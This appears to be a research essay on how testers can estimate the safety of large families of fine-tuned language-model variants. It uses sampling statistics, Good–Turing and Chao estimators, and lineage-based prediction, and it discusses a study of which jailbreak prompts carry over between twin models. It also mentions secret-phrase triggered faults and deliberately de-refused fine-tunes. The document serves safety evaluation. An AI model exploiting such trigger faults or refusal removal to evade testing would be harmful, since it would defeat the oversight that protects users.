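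They tried this on two Claude models and their base models, with prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments, they measured how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but only roughly indicates whether the model would give useful help.

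The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. It could easily miss a fault that only a secret phrase triggers, since responses to ordinary prompts may show no sign of it. Jones and colleagues did not try to forecast the worst variant in a family from a sample of variants. Such a forecast would require danger to increase smoothly from one variant to the next, which is doubtful when a few makers remove safeguards on purpose.

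### False alarms

When dangerous variants are rare, most of the variants that a test flags may be harmless. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and 0.1% of variants are dangerous. Among 100,000 variants, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged variants are dangerous. In a random sample of 1,000, the tester should expect about ten false alarms and about one true detection on average. A sample with no flags would be unusual even if every variant in the family were safe.

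Veterinarians deal with this by retesting every positive until they confirm it or rule it out. Meletis and colleagues explain that surveys for freedom from disease usually treat specificity as perfect for this reason, but they caution that the assumption may fail without confirmatory tests.

If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 81 dangerous variants and about 10 harmless ones would be flagged twice, so 89% of them would be dangerous. But running the same AI judge again isn't an independent test. Llama Guard, which flagged single-letter answers as unsafe, would probably flag them again. The second test should use a different method, such as having an expert read the answers. Retesting also wouldn't find the ten dangerous variants the first test missed, and it would miss another nine.

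When confirming positives is impractical, the tester can allow for some false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how many to allow in programmes against the pork tapeworm. For one blood test, up to 14 positives among 500 people are compatible with a prevalence below 1%. This limit depends heavily on the test's specificity. If the true specificity is higher than the tester assumes, the limit is too generous, and the tester may dismiss real cases as false alarms and wrongly declare the population free of disease.

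## How many kinds of behaviour remain unseen?

A search for a dangerous variant starts from a known danger, such as help with a biological weapon. Other faults are still undiscovered. A tester can't count these directly, but can get some idea of how many kinds a sample missed from the number of kinds that appeared in it only once or twice.

### Butterflies and ciphers

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The answer was 75. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, show how to get the answer by alternately adding and subtracting these counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24, and so on to the end of his table.

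Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a related problem while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. They wanted to know how likely the next item was to be one that had not appeared before. Good published their method in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) gives a better way to estimate the probability of each kind, but a tester who wants only the total probability of all unseen kinds can still use Good and Turing's simple formula.

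### The chance that the next variant shows something new

Suppose a tester examines 1,000 random variants from the family of 100,000 and gives each one a single label, either its main fault or "no fault". The tester finds 90 kinds of fault. Of these, 40 appear in only one variant each and 15 appear in two. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the probability that the next variant is of a kind not yet observed, is

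unseen mass = kinds seen once / sample size = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

To see why this works, suppose the 1,000 results are shuffled and we look at the last one. It shows a new kind of behaviour only if no other variant in the sample has the same label, which is true of exactly 40 of the 1,000. The last test therefore had a 4% chance of revealing a new kind, and the next test should have about the same chance. The next test's chance is slightly lower on average, by at most 1 in 1,000, because it follows 1,000 earlier results instead of 999.

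The argument assumes nothing about how common each kind is, but a guarantee that holds for every possible population is very loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate in a theory of why models invent facts. For a sample of 1,000, its error bound at 95% confidence is 16 percentage points either way. The usual large-sample approximation gives a margin of about 1.6 points, or a range from 2.4% to 5.6%.

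The 4% is a share of all variants, including those without faults. If 300 of the 1,000 variants had a fault, the chance that the next *faulty* variant shows a new kind would be 40/300, or 13%.

The ratio's meaning also depends on how the tester draws the sample. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same ratio to software. It treats each report from a trial user as a draw, so the ratio estimates the share of users who will meet a defect that nobody met in the trial. Similarly, if a tester drew variants in proportion to downloads, the ratio would estimate the chance that the next download, rather than the next variant, shows an unseen kind of behaviour.

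The ratio they call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 57% of samples. A developer who wants a real upper limit has to add a margin to the estimate.

### The smallest number of kinds

An unseen mass of 4% corresponds to about 4,000 variants in the family. They might share some fifty kinds of fault, or each might have its own. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula for the smallest number of kinds that fits the data:

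kinds ≥ observed kinds + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In the example this gives 90 + 40²/30, or about 143 kinds, so the sample has missed at least 53. Kinds seen many times affect the result only through the count of observed kinds. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that abundant species are certain to be detected, so they contain almost no information about the undetected species.

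The formula is easiest to derive by assuming that all the rare kinds are equally common, each appearing λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of kinds that appear never, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With 40 kinds seen once and 15 seen twice, λ is 2 × 15/40 = 0.75, and the number of missed kinds is 40/0.75, or about 53. In reality some kinds are rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing from the sample. The true number of missed kinds is then larger than the formula suggests, so the result is a lower bound.

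The share of kinds already seen therefore has an upper limit, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) points out in applying Chao's formula to music. Here the tester has seen at most 90/143, or 63%, of the kinds of fault, even though the labels already seen apply to about 96% of variants.

Both estimates depend heavily on the kinds seen once, which are also the easiest to get wrong. An AI judge that misreads an odd answer can record a fault that doesn't exist, and that fault is likely to be counted as a kind seen once. If 15 of the 40 kinds seen once were such errors, the unseen mass would fall to 2.5% and the minimum number of kinds would fall from 143 to 96. Checking the 40 by hand takes little effort compared with the other tests.

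### Variants with several faults

These calculations assume that the tester draws at random, recognises a kind when it comes up again, and finds one kind per variant.

Following up a discovery breaks the first assumption. If the tester finds a new fault and then tests 19 relatives that share it, that kind has been seen 20 times instead of once. The estimated unseen mass falls, although the tester has learned nothing about other kinds. Stratified samples are less of a problem, because the tester can divide the number of kinds seen once by the number of tests for each group, then weight the results by group size. Suppose groups A, B and C received 347, 628 and 25 tests, and accounted for 5, 30 and 5 of the 40 kinds seen once. The estimate would then be 3.1% instead of 4%.

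Assuming one kind per variant is unrealistic, since a variant without refusals may help with fraud, insult users and give instructions for a weapon. Ecologists have a similar problem when they record which species live at a site without counting the animals. With this kind of data, called incidence data, f₁ is the number of faults found in exactly one variant and f₂ the number found in exactly two. Chao's formula stays almost the same, and ecologists call this version Chao2. It is one of 12 estimators in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025), a study of software tests that feed a program random inputs.

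However, the Good–Turing ratio now gives the average number of new faults in the next variant rather than the chance that it has any. If the 40 faults came from ten variants with four each, only about 1% of further variants would show a new fault.

Faults also tend to occur together. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) notes that earlier analyses of incidence data assumed each kind appears independently of the others. It drops this assumption but requires a limit on the number of kinds in one draw. Without a limit, every species could live in a single cave, and an expedition would find either all of them or none. A variant that introduces a hundred new faults at once would cause the same problem.

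### How far ahead a sample can predict

An accumulation curve plots the number of kinds found against the number of variants tested. The order of the tests is arbitrary, so testers usually average the curve over many random orders. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. *On species richness and rarefaction* shows that the curve's slope at any point equals the expected unseen mass. At a slope of 4%, finding the next new kind takes about 25 more tests.

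The curve also lets testers compare families fairly when their samples differ in size, using a method ecologists call rarefaction. If one tester finds 90 kinds in 1,000 variants and another finds 50 in 300 variants of a different family, the first can read off the curve how many kinds they would have found in 300 variants and compare that number with 50.

Reading the curve forwards is harder. Good and Toulmin's formula for the number of new kinds is

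new kinds = t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

where t is the number of extra tests divided by the number already done. Suppose that in the example 8 kinds appeared three times, 5 appeared four times and 4 appeared five times. With 500 more tests, t is 0.5 and the formula predicts about 17 new kinds, with a margin of roughly 10.

With 3,000 more tests, t is 3 and the powers of t dominate the sum. The running total after each of the first five terms is 120, −15, 201, −204 and 768. Later researchers reduced these swings by giving less weight to the higher terms. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that these smoothed formulas work for values of t up to some multiple of the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can do better for every population.

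With 1,000 tests, the untested part of the family is 99 times as large as the sample, while the natural logarithm of the sample size is only about 7. A tester therefore can't predict the number of kinds in the whole family without assuming something about the rare ones. With 10,000 tests, the untested part would be 9 times as large as the sample and the logarithm would be about 9.2, so a prediction might just be possible, though the proof doesn't establish the exact limit.

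The next table shows how much the assumption matters. All three curves pass through 90 kinds at 1,000 tests, with a slope of 4%.

| Assumption | Kinds in all 100,000 variants |
|---|---|
| All unseen kinds are equally common | 143 |
| The number of kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of tests | 274 |
| The number of kinds grows as a power of the number of tests | about 700 |

The last row uses a simple method from Eriksson, in which the power is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of kinds observed, here 40/90. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates logarithmic growth for the recurring failures of language models within one application, but acknowledges that the decisive measurement, a discovery curve for one deployed system, is missing.

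### What counts as a kind?

People decide what counts as a kind of fault, whereas butterflies belong to species whether or not anyone catches them. One tester may record "helps with weapons" as a single kind, while another records a separate kind for each weapon. If every faulty transcript counts as its own kind, the next faulty variant is certain to bring a new one, but if all faults count as one kind, there are no new kinds to discover after the first fault.

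Spangher, Ho and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026). For each of five benchmarks, they collected 180 short pieces of prompt text that might improve a model's performance. They grouped pieces that shared enough words and treated each group as a species. When two pieces had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary, nearly every piece was its own species, and the number of species looked unbounded. When a quarter was enough, Chao's formula gave about 191 species for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions.

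The estimate also depended on which model proposed the pieces. For the same benchmark, it was 337 with a small model and 1,061 with a much stronger one. With the small model, leaving out one batch of proposals at a time gave estimates ranging from 159 to 498. The pieces are fragments of prompts, not faults, but testers who group transcripts by similarity would also have to choose a threshold, and a different set of test prompts could uncover different faults.

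The objection rules out any claim about a single correct number of faults in a family. The estimates can still be useful, because a tester can choose definitions that suit a purpose. A developer who plans to repair faults, for example, could count two failures as the same kind if one repair removes both. The unseen mass then estimates the chance that the next variant will need a new repair. The definitions have to be fixed before the tests, since a tester who merges awkward cases afterwards can make the unseen mass as small as desired. Reporting results for both a coarse and a fine grouping would show readers how much the estimates depend on the definitions.

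### Uses in machine learning

No published study appears to have applied these estimators to a population of model variants. Laufer and colleagues suggest that ecological methods could yield insights into model families, but they compare the traits of related models and do not estimate what a sample has missed. Other researchers have applied the estimators to data and to the output of single models.

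*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, April 2026) extends the unseen mass to situations that a data set covers poorly. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a threshold of five examples, it was about 95% both for data from wearable motion sensors and for the main diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

The agreement is weak evidence that the method is general, although Pal and colleagues present it as a sign of this. They divided the sensor data especially finely for this comparison, and a finer division always leaves fewer examples in each situation. They also calculated the results from observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing formula, so situations that never occurred in the data contributed nothing to the results.

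Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how much knowledge language models have that has not yet appeared in their answers. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and checked the names against reference works. GPT-3.5 named more genuine theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total, including theorems it had not yet named, was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

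Those totals are predictions for 100 times as many answers, but the checks on held-out data covered at most three times as many. Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates levelled off at around 80. However, their formula uses a fixed number of terms, and any such formula eventually levels off, whatever the data. The reversal therefore depends on an untested extrapolation.

A more modest use of such estimates, flagging answers that may be wrong, is easier to check. When a model is unsure of an answer, it tends to give answers with different meanings on repeated tries. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and estimated how many distinct meanings the model could produce. If ten answers contain four meanings, two of them seen once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability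 of unseen meanings is 20%, and the estimated number of meanings is 4/0.8, or 5. They compared the results with known correct answers for five models. Two estimators of this type flagged wrong answers better than all but one of the competing methods that need only the model's output.

### Rare kinds and serious harm

The remaining harm can be large even when the unseen mass is small, because the estimate gives the same weight to a new way to be rude and a new way to help with a weapon. An unseen mass of 0.1% corresponds to about 100 variants in the family, and one of them could be more dangerous than all the faults on the tester's list.

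Rare kinds of behaviour can also be important. On four of the five benchmarks that Spangher and colleagues examined, prompt fragments found only once improved scores more on average than those found three or more times. On one of these, whose questions require facts from several documents, the average gains were 2.7 and 0.4 points respectively.

Pal and colleagues offer a version of blind-spot mass that multiplies the probability of each situation by its risk. This works only for situations that someone can list in advance, such as a sensor worn on the wrong side, because a tester can't assign a risk to a fault nobody has thought of.

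The tester can restrict the count to severe faults. Suppose that 3 of the 40 kinds seen once are severe. By the same shuffling argument, the chance that the next variant shows a new severe kind is about 3 in 1,000, which corresponds to about 300 variants in the family. With only three cases, the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 900 variants. This estimate leaves out any fault that the tests can't bring out, because the tester would have recorded variants with such a fault as having none.

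## Can tests on relatives stand in for tests on a variant?

Tests on a variant's relatives give a fair idea of what it knows, but a poor idea of whether it will refuse harmful requests. A hospital considering an untested medical fine-tune therefore has to be careful about relying on results for the fine-tune's base model and siblings.

### Phylogenetic signal

Biologists say that a trait has phylogenetic signal if close relatives resemble each other more than distant relatives do. Body size in mammals has a strong signal, so someone who has weighed several kinds of whale can reasonably guess the weight of another kind.

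A lineage is one model and everything derived from it. Let r be the correlation, across many lineages, between the scores of two variants from the same lineage. If r is 0, the scores of relatives are no more alike than those of variants from different lineages. If r is 1, all the variants in a lineage have the same score, so testing one of them is enough.

In between, the best guess for an untested variant is

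overall average + w × (average of n tested relatives − overall average)

w = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is partial pooling with lineages as the groups. Suppose the average safety score over all lineages is 80, r is 0.2, and one tested sibling scores 60. Then w is 0.2 and the guess is 76. If a hundred tested siblings average 60, the guess falls to about 61.

Testing the hundred siblings gives the lineage's average almost exactly, but at r = 0.2 four-fifths of the variance is between members of the same lineage. The typical error of the guess is therefore still 90% of what it would be with no tested relatives. At r = 0.8 it would be 45%.

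### When a hundred siblings count as five

Resemblance makes relatives better predictors but a worse sample. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r) times what it would be for n independent scores. The n tests are then worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. At r = 0.2, a hundred siblings count as 4.8 independent variants. Even a million siblings would count as only five, because the result can never exceed 1/r.

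The table shows what 1,000 tests are worth at r = 0.2 if the tester picks lineages at random from a large number, then picks variants within each.

| Lineages | Tests in each | Worth in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 48 |
| 50 | 20 | 208 |
| 200 | 5 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

This discount applies only to conclusions about lineages in general. If the tester wants the average of a single lineage, a hundred random members of it count as a hundred tests. A simple random sample of a whole family needs no discount either, because each variant is picked independently of its lineage. The margins of error for the 1,000 random tests in the running example are therefore correct. But all 1,000 variants descend from one base model, so the discount does apply to conclusions about other base models, for which the 1,000 tests might be worth no more than five.

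The shape of real model trees also limits what a tester can learn from descent. Most fine-tunes in a tree are made directly from the root model and differ only in what their makers did to it. A tester who knows only the tree has no reason to expect one of them to be safer than another.

### Parents or siblings?

A tester with results for both a variant's parent and a sibling needs to know which is the better guide. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling fine-tunes resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. They compared the terms in each model's metadata, such as its licence, task and languages, and gave rare terms more weight. Models from the same family tree were more alike than random pairs, and similarity fell with distance in the tree.

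Sibling models were closer to each other than to their parent, whereas random changes should have left each model closer to its parent. The researchers attribute this to shared trends in how makers change models. For example, many base models list several languages, while their fine-tunes tend to list only English.

However, models with the same metadata can behave differently. Two fine-tunes can have the same licence and language tags even though only one refuses harmful requests. The comparison also left out adapters, merges and quantizations.

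The same reasoning does give a simple rule for behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every child's score by a common amount d, and individual children vary around this shift with a standard deviation of s. The average squared difference in score is then d² + s² between parent and child and 2s² between two siblings, so a sibling is the better guide if d is larger than s.

The four Qwen variants in Han and Takahashi's audit illustrate each case. Their scores for accepting harmless requests fell by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so a sibling would predict this trait better than the official model they were compared with. Their safety scores rose by 0.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 13, so the official model would predict safety better than a sibling, but still poorly. Four hand-picked models can't establish either pattern for the whole family, but a tester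 could estimate d and s from a small random pilot.

### Predicting capability

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of predicting a model's performance from its lineage. It uses results for 2,934 models on about 21,000 questions from a public leaderboard that tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

The method gives each model a short list of numbers, its profile, and gives each question a list of the same length. To predict whether a model answers a question correctly, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability. A program adjusts all the lists until the predictions fit the known results. This is matrix factorization, which online shops use to recommend items.

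Tamura and colleagues added a penalty for relatives whose profiles differ:

penalty = sum over all parent–child links of (distance between the two profiles)²

If a parent's profile were the single number 0.6 and its two children had 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty would be 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. This is called a graph-Laplacian penalty because it can be calculated from the Laplacian matrix, L = D − A, where A records which models are linked and D records how many links each model has. The researchers added a similar penalty for questions with similar wording.

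They compared this method with two others. One averages the results of a model's direct relatives. The other, a factor-based method, uses the model's size, its architecture and whether it is a fine-tune or a merge. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true scores.

| Method | 18 variants of Qwen2.5-7B | 200 models of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles with lineage penalty | 0.72 | 0.58 |
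| Average of direct relatives | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Factor-based | 0.46 | 0.26 |

A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variance between variants. With only 18 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.89. The correlation also measures only how well the method ranks models, and it would be the same if every prediction were 20 points too high.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from descent. When Tamura and colleagues varied the strength of the lineage penalty a millionfold, the accuracy for individual answers hardly changed. They interpret this as stability, but it could also mean that the penalty contributes little. Testing the same method without the penalty would help settle this, but the three methods in the table don't include that version.

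The results for simple averaging are easier to interpret because that method uses only relatives. Within the Qwen family, its predictions had a correlation with the true scores of 0.61 on a test of long reasoning problems and 0.43 on specialised science questions, but only 0.18 on instruction following. Fine-tuning apparently changes how a model responds to instructions much more than what it knows. Refusing a request is also a way of responding to an instruction, so relatives may be poor predictors of safety too, although none of the six benchmarks measured refusals.

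The method also needs models to answer questions. Each model used to fit the profiles had answered 1,000, although 50 to 100 were enough to match what the other methods achieved with 500 or more. For a new variant, Tamura and colleagues recommend asking 50 to 100 questions and predicting the rest. In the earlier example, 25 prompts per variant were enough to estimate a family average, and the tester has to load the variant either way. If a variant has answered no questions, only the penalties affect its profile, so two untested siblings with the same parent and no other links should get the same prediction.

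An earlier method avoids the need for a record of descent. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, inferred kinship from what models write. They gave each model 128 unfinished pieces of text from mathematics or computer code and had it continue each one 32 times. Two models count as close if they often continue a text in the same way. The formula comes from population genetics:

similarity = (sum of p × q) / √((sum of p²) × (sum of q²))

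Here p and q are the shares of the two models' answers that begin with a given continuation, and the sums run over all texts and continuations. For example, if there is only one text, and the first model continues it with "the" 75% of the time and "a" 25% of the time, while the second uses each word half the time, the similarity is 0.5/0.56, or 0.89. Identical models would get 1.

Yax and colleagues used these similarities to correctly reconstruct the family tree of five descendants of Mistral 7B. They also predicted scores on six benchmarks for families they had left out when fitting the method. The correlation with the true scores averaged 0.68 overall and 0.64 within families, although it was small or negative for some families and benchmarks. A model has to answer 4,096 short queries, which takes about a tenth as much text as one standard knowledge test. This method can find relatives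 that nobody tagged, but only if the tester can run them.

### Refusals in twin models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a model's refusals depend on its descent. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. The study separated the effects of the text used for pretraining (the long first stage of training, which produces the base model), the particular pretraining run, and chance in the later training that teaches a model to refuse.

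Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models that another team had trained, three on each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a collection of text with rules for filtering it, and the three models trained on it differ only in their random seed. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models with 1 billion weights each, in pairs that differ only in the order of those examples.

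Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's refusal profile is the share of its answers to each prompt that were not refusals. The researchers calculated the correlation between the profiles of every pair of models and corrected it for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. For prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten, the last column of the table shows how often they did the same with the other.

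| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The correlation of 0.984 looks less impressive next to the 0.779 for models with no shared ancestry. All 150 models had the same safety training, and they all tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the hardest prompts. Sharing a pretraining run still raises the correlation much more than sharing data does, both across all 25 recipes and in smaller models with 150 and 300 million weights.

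The resemblance depends on the particular run as well as its settings. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run on their own machines with the same data, code and seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with the originals. A developer who retrains a model from the same recipe therefore can't assume that the old test results still apply.

A correlation between profiles shows whether two models tend to fail on the same prompts, but not whether they fail equally often. If one twin failed twice as often as the other on every prompt, their profiles would still be perfectly correlated. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed each model's average failure rate separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the order of examples in safety training for 19%. These estimates are imprecise,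 and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

These shares also give a value of r for average failure rates. Twins share the recipe and the base model, so r is 0.49 + 0.32, or 0.81. A hundred such copies of one base model would count as only 1.2 independent models for a conclusion about base models in general.

The judge, an AI model called WildGuard, missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which the researchers lowered to 27.8% after checking the labels by hand. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, twins were still more alike than other pairs, though by somewhat less than with WildGuard's labels.

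### Why this does not cover public fine-tunes

The twins in this study differed only in the order of their training examples. Public fine-tunes of one base model differ in data, method, length of training and purpose, and some makers deliberately remove refusals. The study therefore supports predictions within a lineage only if the later training was the same. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other safety data, but all the models they compared in that part also had the same training. They note that they did not test whether a profile survives "a different fine-tune".

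Even a small difference between models before safety training may matter. Lu and colleagues (2026), as cited by Chang and colleagues, compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text. After identical later training, the branches refused differently.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained each of four base models on several tasks, so their results allow a rough estimate of r when the later training differs. Without the multiple-choice task, where the judge made many mistakes, the correlation between siblings' harmfulness scores is about 0.4, half the value for the twins. The 95% interval runs from zero to above 0.9 because there are only four base models. A better study would take many base models and many public recipes, train every combination, and compare refusals prompt by prompt.

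### Where EU rules let one test cover another model

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which could pose "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company has to show three things for each risk:

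1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

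A company whose model qualifies does not have to bring in independent evaluators or publish a summary of its risk report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two models.

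The reference model must normally have passed the full assessment itself. A model that was on the market before the code came out can also qualify, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Published copies of the code differ in some details. The version dated 10 July 2025 lists architecture and affordances (what a model has access to, such as tools) among the differences that count under the third condition. The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* leaves these out, but requires the benchmarks to cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. A model with the same weights and new tools might pass under one wording but not the other, so a company should check the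 Commission's current official text.

The benchmark condition is reasonable for a smaller model with the same safeguards, since a less capable model can usually do less harm. It would be a poor check on a fine-tune. Pandey and colleagues found that training on harmful answers can make a model much easier to attack while hardly changing its capability scores. Such a variant would pass the benchmarks, so only the third condition could exclude it, and that condition covers only differences the company knows about or could learn from other evidence.

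Most public variants are outside the code in any case. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them. Those providers do have to consider what others might do to their models, because the code calls for testing safeguards against attacks, including fine-tuning.

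### Does compute track changes in behaviour?

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations in training) used for the original. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that the threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose own fine-tunes always count as the same model.

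The guidelines behind this threshold are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

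Almost no fine-tune comes near the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), someone fine-tuning the whole model would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A typical set of 10,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each contains 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that amount.

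The Commission uses compute as a sign of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. No published study appears to have tested how well compute predicts changes in behaviour, but fine-tuning experiments suggest that it is a poor guide to safety. In those experiments, the content of the training data mattered far more than the amount of compute. Nikkumbh and colleagues made a model's Korean answers less safe by training it on only 1,800 harmless examples, while Fraser and colleagues did little damage by training a model on its own answers.

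A variant that stays below the threshold could behave very differently from its base model, so a tester can't infer from its legal status whether the base model's results apply to it. The threshold may still make sense as a way to spare small developers paperwork, which is how the Commission explains it.

### Copies and merges

Tests on an original model are most informative about a derived model when the derived model's maker tried to change nothing. Yax and colleagues found that quantized copies write more like the original as models get larger, so results for a large model are a better guide to its quantized copies than results for a small model are to its own. But they compared text continuations, and a copy could still differ on the few prompts that the original only just refuses.

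Merges are the hardest case because they have several parents. Half of the 18 Qwen variants tested by Tamura and colleagues were merges, but they report no separate result for merges. Their penalty also weights every link equally. For an untested merge, the penalty is smallest when the predicted profile is the plain average of its parents' profiles, so a merge made of 90% of one model and 10% of another gets the same prediction as an even blend.

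Even if a merge's score were the average of its parents' scores, one parent's score would only partly predict it. For unrelated parents whose scores vary equally, the correlation between one parent's score and the merge's would be 1/√2, or 0.71, with two parents and 0.5 with four. A tester therefore needs results for all the parents, but uploaders do not always list the parents.

A merged model's refusal rate may not be close to the average of its parents' rates. If one parent fulfils 2% of harmful requests and the other 90%, the average is 46%, but the merge could refuse nearly all of them or almost none, because small changes in weights can have large effects on behaviour. The merge may well inherit most of its parents' knowledge, so a tester could reasonably use the parents' science exam scores as a first estimate of the merge's score, but would have to test the merge itself to find out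 what it refuses.

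## Can a cheap test be run on every variant?

A tester can run a cheap test, or screen, on every variant they can download. This produces a list of suspect variants, but it will probably miss some dangerous ones. A screen can be a few questions, a calculation on the weights, or an inspection by an AI auditor or the company that hosts the fine-tuning.

### A few questions for each variant

In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 fine-tunes to find out whether the most downloaded models are also the best. The models came from four trees: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 2,500 questions drawn at random from a collection of tests in science, common sense, general knowledge, programming and school maths. The researchers called a model a hidden gem if it scored in the top 1% of its tree and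 higher than every model in the tree's top 1% by downloads.

They found gems in all four trees. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the popular models and the best gems. The best gem for maths may be a different model from the best gem overall.

| Tree | Maths, popular | Maths, gem | All tasks, popular | All tasks, gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.5 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
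| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 92.1 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 96.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |

Across all tasks combined, the best official version ranked only between 30th and 62nd in its tree. Users were unlikely to find a better one, because over 90% of the gems had no documentation of the performance that made them stand out.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck, because the highest of several hundred scores tends to overstate how good that model is. With 2,500 questions, a score of 79% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as the overall gain in the Qwen2.5-7B tree. The 12.8-point gain in maths in the Llama tree is too large to be explained by luck. Training on the benchmark's public questions could produce such a gain, so a user should retest a gem on new questions.

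Asking every model 2,500 questions takes a lot of compute, so Kahana and colleagues also looked for a method that needs fewer. They started from sequential halving, which searches for the best of many options using a fixed number of queries. Every model answers a few questions, the worse half is dropped, the rest answer more, and so on until one model is left. They changed the method so that all models in a round answer the same questions, which keeps differences in question difficulty from skewing the comparison. They also kept only 100 models after the first round, because most uploads were poor or broken and a few questions were enough to show it.

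The Llama tree contained about 540 models, judging by the average rank of a random pick. An average of 50 questions per model gives a budget of 27,000 answers, compared with 1.35 million for the complete test. A first round of ten questions per model uses 5,400 answers. That leaves 21,600 for the 100 models that remain, an average of 216 each.

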